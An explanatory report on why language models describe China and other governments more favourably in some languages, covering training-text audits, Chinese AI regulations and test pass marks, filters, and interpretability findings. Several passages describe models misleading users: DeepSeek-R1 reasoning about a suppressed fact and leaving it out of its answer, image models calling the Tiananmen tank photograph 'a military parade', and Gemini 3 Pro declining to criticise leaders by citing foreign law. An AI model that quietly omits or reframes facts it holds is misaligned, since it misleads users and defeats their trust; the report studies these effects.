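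By itself, the experiment is evidence that training text affects a model's answers, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. The starting model and post-training were the same, so the change in answers came from the text, and no developer had to intend it. The experiment's 80% is the share of comparisons that a specially trained small model won against its own baseline, whereas the 69% to 88% in the audits of commercial models comes from comparing one model's answers in two languages. Because the figures measure different things, their similarity doesn't mean that the effects are of similar size.

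### Translating the question behind the scenes

A company could close the language gap without retraining its model by translating Chinese questions into English, having the model answer in English, and translating the answers back. Chinese and English users would then get much the same answer, apart from translation errors. This is practical, since earlier work cited by Wendler and colleagues found that translating prompts into English can improve a model's performance in other languages.

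The influence would remain, however, because the Chinese news in the experiment by Waight and colleagues also shifted the English answers. Suppose that state text moves a model's Chinese answers 4 points towards Beijing's position on some scale, and its English answers 1 point. The gap is

4 − 1 = 3 points.

With hidden translation, both groups of users get the English answer and the gap is 0. Chinese users now get a less slanted answer, which is an improvement if the state text was the problem. But everyone still gets an answer 1 point off, and a test that compares the two languages can no longer detect that error.

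Translation would also leave the model's parameters unchanged, so anyone who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it without the translation step would get the original Chinese answers. Translation also works poorly for some tasks, such as the essays and work documents that Chinese-language users often request. A service that drafted these in English and translated them could lose the style and phrasing the user wanted, and one that wrote directly in Chinese would again draw on Chinese text.

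English answers can also lack information that a model has learned in another language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of prompting a model across languages on factual questions in 17 languages. These methods brought out facts that ordinary prompting had missed and made the answers more consistent. Translating every question into English before answering would lose some of that knowledge and make the English account of China the standard for everyone.

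A developer could instead ask the model in both languages and compare the replies before answering. If the replies disagreed on a question such as whether rural children can attend city schools, that would be a reason to check the facts. But Diskind and colleagues tested factual recall, and their method helps less with a question such as whether a leader did more good than harm, because someone would still have to decide what a fair answer is.

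## Is the cause state control, or ordinary differences between languages?

State control of the media fits the language gap in Western models better than any other single explanation, but some of the others could account for part of it. An American model might describe the Chinese government more warmly in Chinese for reasons that have little to do with propaganda or censorship. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their results, taken alone, has other and possibly more benign explanations, but they argue that state control best explains all of the results together.

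There are four main explanations other than state control. Chinese speakers may sincerely think better of their government than English speakers do, and write accordingly. Political Chinese may be more formal than political English, so a neutral answer sounds respectful. The model may infer from a question in Chinese that the user is Chinese, and tailor its answer to them. Or the Chinese answers may be reasonable and the English ones too harsh, because English-language coverage of China is slanted.

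| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| State control of the media | A wide gap for countries with an unfree press and little or none for the rest |
| Sincere national views | Kinder answers about a country in its own language, even where the press is free |
| Formal register | Kinder answers in Chinese about every government |
| Guessing the user's nationality | A smaller gap when a user writing in Chinese says they are not Chinese |
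| Slanted English coverage | A smaller gap when another language replaces English in the comparison |

### Does Chinese make every government sound better?

Formal register is the weakest of these explanations. If formal Chinese made governments sound better, it would do so for the American and British governments as well as China's, but the audits found no consistent preference for the Chinese answers on questions about Britain or the United States.

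Chinese has set phrases for China's own institutions, and a model that uses them repeats the government's description of itself. This ordinary feature of the language probably contributes to the gap. However, Waight and colleagues note that the government imposes much of this wording on the news media, especially on sensitive subjects. To that extent, the wording is one way state control reaches the model.

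### Thirty-seven countries

If state control causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show one too. To test this, Waight and colleagues looked for languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, because that country's media probably supply much of the text in that language about the country's politics. They started with 160 languages in Common Crawl and kept the official national languages that met this condition and that commercial models could write well enough. This left 37 countries, from Turkmenistan and Vietnam to Norway and Sweden. China is not among them, so the result doesn't depend on the Chinese case.

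In early 2025 the team gave two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 prompts about these countries (about 134 per country), each in English and in the country's own language. As in the team's audits on China, a language model judged which translated answer was more favorable to the country. The team measured press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

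The less free a country's press, the more often the judge preferred the answer in the home language. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favorable in both languages, and the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favorable in the home language.

National feeling alone does not easily explain this. If people everywhere wrote more warmly about their own country, answers in Norwegian should favor Norway. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news, which would make a free press harsher on its own government.

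The team also asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The trend did not appear in those answers, so models are not simply more favorable about every government in the languages of less free countries. The result also held with five other measures of censorship and media freedom, although the correlation was weaker for the measure of a state's technical capacity to censor the internet. This is because media freedom can be limited even where the government has little such capacity, as in Haiti.

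Differences were much smaller for questions about leaders than for questions about countries and institutions, particularly in the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid discussing individual politicians.

### What a correlation of −0.89 can show

Messing (2026), one of the *Nature* team, repeated the test on newer models. He reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how favorable the home-language answers were relative to the English ones. A value of −1 would mean that all the countries lie exactly on a falling line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for:

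(−0.89)² ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

That correlation is very strong for a comparison of countries. But Messing reports 38 countries where the paper has 37, and he doesn't explain whether he correlated individual results or averages over several models. Averaging usually strengthens a correlation because it removes random variation. The figure measures how closely the answers follow press freedom, not how much they change with it.

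This correlation, however strong, does not establish cause, because press systems were not randomly assigned to countries. Countries with an unfree press also differ from the others in wealth, history and the amount of text they put online. The countries are also not all independent cases. Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan are all former Soviet republics in the same region, and more prompts about each would not make them independent.

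The amount of text is the most serious of these problems. Suppose that two governments each publish 1,000 web pages about politics and censor nothing. In a small language everyone else writes another 1,000 pages, and in a large one another 99,000. The government's share is

1,000 / 2,000 = 50% in the small language

1,000 / 100,000 = 1% in the large one.

Even without censorship, official text would make up far more of what a model learns in a language with little text online. A referee for *Nature* suggested that both the amount of online text and the state's capacity to suppress speech might matter. The paper's extra measures of censorship address suppression, but the checks it lists don't adjust for the amount of online text.

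A side study by Waight and colleagues shows that an official body can influence a model's answers in one language without controlling the press. The team collected 1,128 recommended ages for childhood vaccine doses in 59 countries and asked three models about them in each country's main language. The most common answer in every language was the age recommended in the United States. But where a country's recommendation differed from the US one, the models were more likely to give the country's own if a larger share of the language's speakers lived there. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate rose from about 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers to almost 17% for one with 98%.

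Health ministries can have this effect without censoring anyone, because they publish the same information repeatedly in a language that few other countries use. A government that controls its press has the same advantage and can also remove competing accounts. The vaccine study supports the idea that training text from a dominant institution affects a model's answers, but it also shows that a difference between answers in two languages is not in itself a sign of censorship.

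### Is English the problem?

The English answers could also produce the pattern across countries. A judge who compares a home-language answer with an English one responds to the difference

*h* − *e*,

where *h* is how favorable the home-language answer is and *e* how favorable the English one is. If English-language media are harsher on governments that restrict the press, *e* falls as press freedom falls. The difference then grows even if *h* is the same everywhere.

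Waight and colleagues shared this concern, so they repeated the test on a random 30% of the prompts, replacing English first with Spanish and then with Chinese. Chinese is a harder test because Chinese state media also defend authoritarian governments abroad. A Chinese answer about Turkmenistan might already be favorable, which leaves less room for the Turkmen answer to be more favorable. The pattern held with Spanish for all four models, and with Chinese for all except Claude Sonnet. Hostile English coverage is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the gap follows press freedom.

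Results on China support the same conclusion, since the Portuguese answers in the 11-model study from Tsinghua stayed close to the English ones. But Spanish and Portuguese are not fully independent of English, because news in those languages may draw on English-language reports. If English coverage of China is unfair, some of that unfairness probably reaches the Spanish and Portuguese answers too.

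### One language in two scripts

Comparing Simplified with Traditional Chinese removes many of the differences between Chinese and English. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt gave seven Western models the same prompts in both scripts between November 2024 and January 2025. Two models each came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the seventh was Meta's Llama 3.2. Every prompt had the form "Tell me about Taiwan", with the same grammar and meaning in both scripts.

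The researchers used 1,147 sensitive subjects, consisting of 582 keywords known to trigger censorship on the Chinese internet, 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained for exercising their rights, and 65 subjects chosen by hand. As a control they used 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They sent each prompt ten times.

The most striking differences are in the sample answers from ChatGPT. Asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, it described their language, festivals and farming and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. Asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, mass detention and genocide. On Tiananmen Square, the Simplified answer mentioned the student protests of 1989, while the Traditional one added that the authorities had used troops and caused many casualties. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such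 differences are.

Ahmed and colleagues measured the differences in several ways. One program scored how opinionated each answer was, whether positive or negative, on the theory that censorship makes text blander. A second program, trained to distinguish the censored encyclopedia Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, classified answers by whether they resembled censored writing. It correctly classified 91% of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*' Chinese edition. The team also trained word embeddings on the answers to measure how closely each subject was associated with positive and negative adjectives.

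The table lists the models with a statistically significant difference in the expected direction when asked in Chinese.

| Expected difference | Sensitive subjects | Also on random nouns |
|---|---|---|
| More opinionated in Traditional | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| More like censored text in Simplified | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 |
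| Closer to opinionated adjectives in Traditional | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Of the 11 significant differences on sensitive subjects, 5 also appeared on the control set of random nouns, where censorship can't explain them. Those 5 differences may not have been equally large on both sets. The sensitive set was also more than twice the size of the control, which made a difference of any given size easier to detect on sensitive subjects. For the Claude models, the second measure showed the opposite of what censorship would predict, with the classifier labeling a substantial portion of their Traditional answers as censored and almost none of their Simplified ones.

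Refusals don't support the censorship explanation either. Together, the seven models refused 9,835 prompts in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified, the opposite of what we would expect from exposure to censored text. Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference, and without it the totals are 5,443 and 5,185. The researchers counted a significant difference in refusals as possible evidence of censorship bias whichever script had more of them, so almost any inconsistency between the scripts would qualify.

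The tone of the answers is closer to what we would expect from state control. Six of the seven models, all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were on average more positive in Simplified Chinese about subjects associated with the government, such as Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, and more positive in Traditional Chinese about detained dissidents. The team did not report significance tests for these averages. The study of DeepSeek-R1 in two scripts and English found a difference in the same direction in OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

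Ahmed and colleagues call their evidence of greater bias in Simplified Chinese "conclusive", which is too strong given the results on random nouns. They are more careful when discussing limitations, and accept that cultural differences and unequal amounts of training text could also contribute.

### What still differs between the two groups of writers

Text in the two scripts has the same grammar but comes from different political settings. Many people who write in Traditional characters live in Taiwan, which Beijing claims, or in Hong Kong, where Beijing's influence has become a major political dispute. They would have reasons to criticize the Chinese government even if the mainland had no censorship. The Chinese diaspora uses both scripts, in countries with and without internet censorship.

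Models also treat Simplified and Traditional Chinese differently outside politics. *Characterizing Bias* (2025) asked models to name items from their definitions, using items that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan. Most models gave the right regional word more often in Simplified than in Traditional, and the paper suggests that a shortage of Taiwanese terms in the training text partly explains this. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of correct answers rose in Simplified but not in Traditional.

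When the models made mistakes in Traditional Chinese, they often understood the definition but used the mainland word. They may therefore draw partly on mainland text even when answering in the script used in Taiwan. If mainland political descriptions carry over into Traditional answers in the same way, comparing the scripts understates the effect of mainland text. But a shortage of Traditional text could also cause differences between the scripts that are unrelated to censorship, as it may have done with the random nouns.

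### Other countries' disputes

The language of the question also affects answers about politics outside China. In a study cited by Ahmed and colleagues, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked chatbots about the Russian government in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Google's chatbot followed known Russian information controls more closely when asked in Russian, and it tended to repeat false information about Vladimir Putin's opponents. This is consistent with state control as the cause, but a company's own safeguards might also work differently in Russian.

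Territorial disputes could provide a clearer test. *This Land is Your, My Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses them to evaluate geopolitical bias, and Waight and colleagues cite it among research showing that models answer questions of fact and opinion inconsistently across languages. The most useful disputes are between two countries with a free press. If a model assigned the land to whichever country's language the user wrote in, the two national points of view would be enough to explain the difference, without censorship.

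*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Buyl and colleagues, compares developers. That comparison can't isolate the effect of language in the same way, because a developer's region affects much else besides language.

### Guesses about the user

The least-tested explanation is that models adapt to a user's presumed nationality. The simplest version, in which a model flatters whatever country the user seems to come from, does not fit the results from the 37 countries, because the models did not flatter Norwegians or Swedes. But a model might become cautious when the user seems to live under a repressive government. Gemini 3 Pro did something like this when it cited Thai and Cambodian criminal law as a reason not to criticize those countries' leaders. Such caution would produce the same correlation with press freedom as state control of the training text.

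Ahmed and colleagues also asked their questions in English and told the models which Chinese script to answer in. Six of the seven models were still significantly more opinionated when answering in Traditional than in Simplified, so the script of the question was not the only cause. But a request for an answer in Simplified characters is also a clue about the user. A better test would be to ask the same Chinese question several times, with the user claiming to be from Beijing, Taipei or Oslo, and see whether the gap changed.

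The experiment on Llama 2 shows that a gap can arise without the model guessing the user's nationality. The training text changed the model's answers even though the questions, and any clues they gave about the user, stayed the same. Such guesses may still add to the gap in commercial models.

### Sincere views on a censored web

Of the four alternatives, ordinary opinion is the hardest to rule out. Training Llama 2 on general Chinese web pages also made its answers more favorable, though less than training on scripted news did, and those pages may reflect what many Chinese people think about their government.

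Mainland Chinese writing may reflect people's sincere opinions, but it may also reflect what they thought was safe to publish, or what remained after censors deleted the rest. Even a sincere opinion can come from years of reading controlled news. Writing by Chinese speakers in Taiwan and abroad can't show what mainland writers would have said without censorship, because the two groups differ in much more than their freedom to publish.

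## What do Chinese developers do on purpose?

Chinese developers limit their models' political answers on purpose, and the government requires them to. Rules in force since August 2023 ban certain political content from public chatbots. Under the supporting technical standards, companies should filter their training data, test their models and retrain them when the answers are unacceptable. Tests of finished models show restrictions that fit these rules, but usually can't show which step of development caused a particular answer.

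### The rules and who they apply to

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image, along with ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The ban on harming the nation's image is the vaguest, since it could cover almost any serious criticism of the government.

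Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop or remove it, report the matter, and also correct the model itself through further training.

The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't directly require Moonshot to restrict what Kimi tells a user in Slovakia. But a company that wants to give foreign users different answers has to build and maintain a second version of its model, or rely on filters it can switch off abroad.

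*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes the assessment a company must complete before filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard known as GB/T 45654-2025, builds on it and took effect on 1 November 2025. Several of the companies whose models appear in this research helped write the tests. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft both documents, Zhipu and Baichuan the first, and DeepSeek the second.

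TC260 also requires any company that builds a service on someone else's model to use one that is on file with the authorities. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to use its model therefore has a commercial reason to build the restrictions into the model itself. CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025.

### What a model has to pass

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of socialist core values, including subversion, harm to the national image and separatism. The others include discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical information. The company writes its own questions for each risk and may run the tests itself.

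| Test | Minimum number of questions written | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

CEIAS gives the same figures of 2,000 questions, 90% and 5%, but counts the harmless questions among the 2,000, whereas both documents put them in a separate set. The 2025 standard makes the 90% pass mark a requirement in its main text but puts the two refusal limits in an appendix of reference methods.

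As written, the refusal test is stricter about politics than the main test. Suppose a company writes only the minimum number of questions about the three most political risks, which are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. In the main test, these make up 150 of the 2,000 questions (3 × 50), or 7.5%, so a model could fail all of them and still score 92.5%. In the refusal test, they make up 60 of the 500 questions (3 × 20), or 12%, so a model that answered all of them could refuse at most 88% of the questions and would fail.

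Because of the third test, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The test's questions must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", and the model has to answer nearly all of them. Its answers must also avoid harming the national image. An answer that favors the government passes both tests, while a refusal counts against the model in one and a frank answer may count against it in the other. The rules therefore give developers a reason to replace refusals with slanted answers.

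How strict the tests are in practice depends on the questions, which companies don't publish. CEIAS points out that a model can stay under the 5% limit and still refuse many harmless questions close to a sensitive subject, if the company's own test doesn't include them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures while Chinese companies compete hard and update their models quickly.

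The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so a developer can't meet it just by putting a filter in front of an unrestricted model.

### Rules on training data

Both documents require a company to sample each data source before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of the material contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which includes all eight core-values risks, the company may not use that source. This also excludes acceptable text. If 600 of a news site's 10,000 articles contain banned content, the company may not use the other 9,400 either.

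The company must then filter the data it has collected, using keywords, software classifiers and human checks. In a manual sample of at least 4,000 items, 96% must be free of banned content, and in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must be.

TC260 went further and banned training on any information that China's cybersecurity rules block. The data-source rules in the 2025 standard don't repeat that ban. Both documents tell companies to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", but don't give a ratio. The Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, so it covers much of the text in Traditional characters.

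A more detailed standard covers only training data. CSET has translated the same two agencies' draft of it, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. China finalized the standard in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published its translation.

These duties make it harder to separate inherited slant from deliberate political tuning. A developer that deletes critical articles before pretraining acts deliberately, but it doesn't teach the model any particular answer, because the model just learns from what is left. Someone who examined only the finished model would find it hard to tell whether the developer had deleted the articles or the government had removed them from the web.

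The filters also don't seem to remove everything. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese but answered accurately in English, so it must have learned about the 1989 killings from its training data. Zhipu, or the company whose data it used, had left the information in, at least in English.

### How post-training can set political limits

TC260 tells companies to correct unsafe answers through "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning". Developers everywhere use these methods in post-training.

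In supervised training, the developer writes or selects sample replies, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones. If the sample reply to every question about Taiwan's status begins with the official position, the model learns to begin that way too. Refusal training works the same way, with sample replies that decline to answer. The developer also needs to include ordinary questions with full answers, or the model may start refusing ordinary questions too.

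In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices as a score, called the reward. Further training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, without letting the model drift too far from its earlier behavior. In a common version, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β),

where *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior.

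Suppose a model answers a question frankly 80% of the time and gives an official-sounding reply 20% of the time, so the odds of the official reply are 0.25. If the official reply's reward is 1 point higher and β is 0.25, training multiplies those odds by e⁴, or about 55. This raises the odds to about 13.7, a probability of 93%. The model now rarely gives the frank reply, although it may still hold all the information in that reply.

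The people who label the examples therefore have a lot of influence. Under the 2025 standard, a company must assess its labelers and train them in the relevant laws, and a second person must approve every item of safety data.

Western developers use the same methods to stop models from helping with weapons or producing hate speech. The Chinese documents have many of the same aims, and TC260 also warns companies about models that could help create biological weapons. So the same kind of training can make a model refuse to discuss a protest or to explain how to make nerve gas. The choice of examples and the rules for judging them make the training political.

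### Why the limits may be tighter in Chinese

Doing most of the political post-training in Chinese can by itself create a language gap, even if the model started out the same in both languages and nobody planned for them to differ. In the example above, suppose the reward model was trained on comparisons of Chinese replies and its preference carries over only partly to English. In English, the official reply might then score only 0.2 points higher. Training would multiply its odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2, raising its probability from 20% to 36%, compared with 93% in Chinese.

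Testing can have a similar effect, because a company stops correcting its model once it passes. The question banks in TC260's 2024 document had no language requirement, so a company could apparently have tested its model in Chinese alone. Since November 2025, the 2025 standard has required the questions to cover every language that the service supports. But it doesn't set a separate pass mark for each language. If nine-tenths of the questions are in Chinese, a model that gives acceptable answers to 98% of those and only 20% of the English ones scores

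0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 20% = 90.2%,

and passes.

When CEIAS ran its tests in April 2026, the new requirement had been in force for five months, and GLM-5 still had a 54-point gap on the most affected topics. Zhipu may have followed the rules, because the required tests check for banned content, and an English answer about Australian foreign policy passes without praising the Chinese Communist Party. The standards don't require such praise in Chinese either, so the praise in GLM-5's Chinese answers may be an unintended effect of training the model on other political questions.

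An American attempt to retrain a Chinese model also suggests that post-training doesn't always carry over between languages. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its refusals, but in xlr8harder's small test, the resulting model, R1 1776, still refused many requests in Chinese. The test doesn't show whether refusals taught in Chinese reach English, because removing refusals is a different task from teaching them. Still, both tasks would be easy if the model shared everything it learned between languages.

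### Filters around the model

The standards also require companies to run service filters that check what users type. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks, and companies should update it weekly. The language requirement for the question banks doesn't cover this list, so a Chinese-only list appears to be enough. The lists are not public, but CEIAS expects them to include the names of top leaders and words such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Tibet.

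TC260 told companies to take measures such as suspending service to a user who enters banned content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company set these limits. Rules like these can explain the account suspensions that Pan and Xu encountered in their manual tests. Models that run on a phone must also include a keyword filter on the device.

Some filters check the answer instead of the question. Chatbots usually display an answer a few words at a time, so if the filter finds a problem partway through, the user may see several sentences appear and then vanish. In that case the model did answer, and separate software removed the text.

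*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) documents one filter in use. The study tested whether models would write social media posts for state propaganda campaigns. As a check, it also requested posts about 50 factual claims critical of the Chinese government, such as claims about its mass detention of Uyghurs. It requested a post about each claim in four ways, for a total of 200 English prompts. When these were sent to Kimi K3, Moonshot's service rejected 55 of them with a content-filter error.

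The table compares these claims with 50 uncontroversial ones, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. It shows how often each model wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

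The visible filter explains only part of Kimi's result. Kimi wrote about 48 of 200 posts, or 24%. Excluding the 55 blocked prompts, it wrote about 48 of 145, or 33%, which is still far below 88%. The model's own training most likely explains the rest of the gap.

GLM 5.2 wrote posts critical of China almost as readily as posts about the Olympics. Its developer, Zhipu, must follow the same Chinese rules as Moonshot and DeepSeek, so those rules don't force a model to avoid writing such posts in English. Quelle and colleagues tested only English, so how GLM 5.2 would respond in Chinese is unknown. They caution that their method generally can't distinguish the effects of a model's training from those of a filter added by its provider.

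### Inside DeepSeek-R1

According to CEIAS, *R1dacted* ran DeepSeek-R1 locally, out of reach of DeepSeek's filters, and found that the censorship was in the model itself. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* reports that *R1dacted* distinguished outright refusals from templated answers. Because the model ran locally, both kinds of response must come from its training. The refusals suggest post-training in particular, because web pages rarely contain polite refusals to answer questions.

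R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives material censored in China. Chinese authorities had suppressed at least one article on each topic. In February and March 2025, the researchers used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on every topic.

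For 12 topics, R1 returned neither reasoning nor an answer. Four of these produced the error message "Content Exists Risk" and the other eight a blank reply. For the rest, Qiu and colleagues calculated

relevance = topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning × 100.

If the reasoning contained four words from the topic and the answer only one, the score was 25. The score was 0 on 72 topics (11.1% of the total), meaning that R1 reasoned about the question but used none of its key terms in the answer. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and ideology, and historical events, and never with science and technology or the environment.

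The score of 0 shows that R1 dropped the subject, but not that it knew anything about it. The score counts words from the question, which a model can repeat in its reasoning without having any relevant facts. A second comparison gives better evidence that facts were missing from R1's answers. The researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers more often left out references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilization, and sometimes added language that matched state propaganda. This comparison could miss some omissions because V3 may have political restrictions too. V3 would also word its answers differently for reasons unrelated to those restrictions.

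None of 20 topics unrelated to China produced a blank reply or a score of 0. That is a small comparison group. If 11% of all topics scored 0 regardless of politics, the chance of finding none among 20 would be

0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10,

or about one in ten. The pattern among the sensitive topics is more convincing, because the answers went off the subject mostly in areas that the Chinese government controls closely.

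Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service, and DeepSeek hasn't said whether any filter acts between the reasoning and the answer. So their results alone can't show whether the model or a filter removed the sensitive material. But when R1's reasoning contains a sensitive fact that wasn't in the question and its answer leaves that fact out, missing training data can't explain the omission.

### A feature for the Party's position

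Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for political restrictions inside the models. They trained a program called a crosscoder to break down a model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce, into features, which are patterns that often correspond to a recognizable idea:

activations ≈ sum of (strength of each feature × its pattern).

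A crosscoder analyzes two models at once and tends to find features that both share. The researchers changed its design to reserve some features for each model alone. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chat conversations. They didn't set up the crosscoder to look for politics.

The researchers labeled one of the features found only in Qwen "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. When they changed its strength, Qwen's answers on sensitive topics became more or less censored and moved towards or away from the Party's account. The feature therefore helps cause the restricted answers. The researchers found a similar feature in a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained when they compared it with an OpenAI model.

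The discovery shows that something in Qwen's training gave it a distinct internal pattern for the Party's position, but it doesn't show that Alibaba put the pattern there on purpose. Both models had been through pretraining and post-training, and either stage could have produced the feature. In Llama, the same method found a feature for "American exceptionalism", which made the model assert American superiority. No American content rule requires this of Meta, so a national outlook can probably form in a model without anyone ordering it. Bricken works at Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba and DeepSeek, although the pair also reported on the American models' features.

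### From refusal to slanted answers

Alibaba's image models have become less likely to refuse and more likely to give the government's version of events. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* tested nine open-weight models in August 2026, including four generations of Alibaba's, from Qwen2-VL to Qwen3.5. The researchers asked each model to describe 200 images in Chinese and English, on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests. A model that calls the photograph of a man blocking tanks near Tiananmen Square "a military parade" hides what happened without refusing to answer.

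Users can recognize a refusal and look for the information elsewhere. They are less likely to notice when a confident description leaves out the main fact.

The pass marks would encourage this change, since a model fails if it refuses too many ordinary questions about China. However, TC260 set this limit in February 2024, before Alibaba released any of these four models, so the limit alone doesn't explain why they differ. The later models are also slightly larger, and Qwen3.5 has a different architecture.

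Better image recognition may account for part of the rise. The study found that slanted descriptions depend on whether a model recognizes the subject, and that for some famous images they persisted even when only a silhouette was left. A newer model that recognizes more people and events can describe more of them in the government's terms, even if Alibaba hasn't changed its political training.

The language gap in this study doesn't look specific to Chinese developers. The overall rates of 15.98% in Chinese and 5.85% in English mean that Chinese prompts roughly tripled the odds of a slanted response:

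(0.1598 / 0.8402) / (0.0585 / 0.9415) ≈ 3.1.

The change in odds was about the same for the seven Chinese models as for the two others, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Mistral's Pixtral. The Chinese models gave slanted responses more often overall, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on which model judged the responses. If Chinese developers' political training caused this, it seems to have made slanted responses more common in both languages.

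## Can inherited slant be told apart from deliberate tuning?

Researchers can only partly separate inherited slant from deliberate tuning. Training text alone does not easily explain why Chinese models refuse so many questions, so deliberate tuning is the more likely cause of most refusals. The evidence doesn't yet show how much each cause contributes to slanted answers.

### Refusals by nine models

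In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu tried to separate the causes by counting refusals. In June 2023 they wrote 145 questions in Chinese, all in the form "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu", and translated them into English. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that it had blocked individually before blocking the whole site in 2015.

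They put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones. Seven date from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, from 2025. Each model received each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, although Baidu's Ernie Bot did not complete all 100 at every setting. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in Chinese.

| Model | Developer's country | Refused |
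|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | United States | about 2% |
| Llama 2 | United States | 1.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0% |
| GPT-4o | United States | about 0% |

Of the nine models, the four Chinese ones have the four highest rates. If the developer's country made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126, because there are 126 ways to pick four models out of nine. The true chance is somewhat higher because the American models come from only two companies, but the difference by country of origin is clearly real.

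Pan and Xu then tested whether Chinese models refused because of the Chinese text they had learned from. If so, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but for each model the gap between its Chinese and English refusal rates was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

The origin gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics such as Deng Xiaoping, the 1911 Revolution and China's charity law. If Chinese models were simply weaker, or if their developers were serving different customers, the models should have differed from American ones on these questions too. Answer length showed the same pattern. When DeepSeek didn't refuse, its answers averaged about 400 characters across all the questions but about 600 on the less sensitive ones. GPT-3.5's answers were only slightly longer on the less sensitive ones.

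Pan and Xu conclude that government regulation may be an important cause of the refusals, but they also say that their study is observational and doesn't establish causation.

### Two gaps in one table

The table below illustrates the argument, with the developer's country in the rows and the language in the columns. Pan and Xu give the English refusal rates only in a chart, so the English figures here are invented. The Chinese-language figures are averages of the published rates, excluding Ernie Bot, which they did not test in English.

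| Refusals | Chinese prompts | English prompts (invented) | Language gap |
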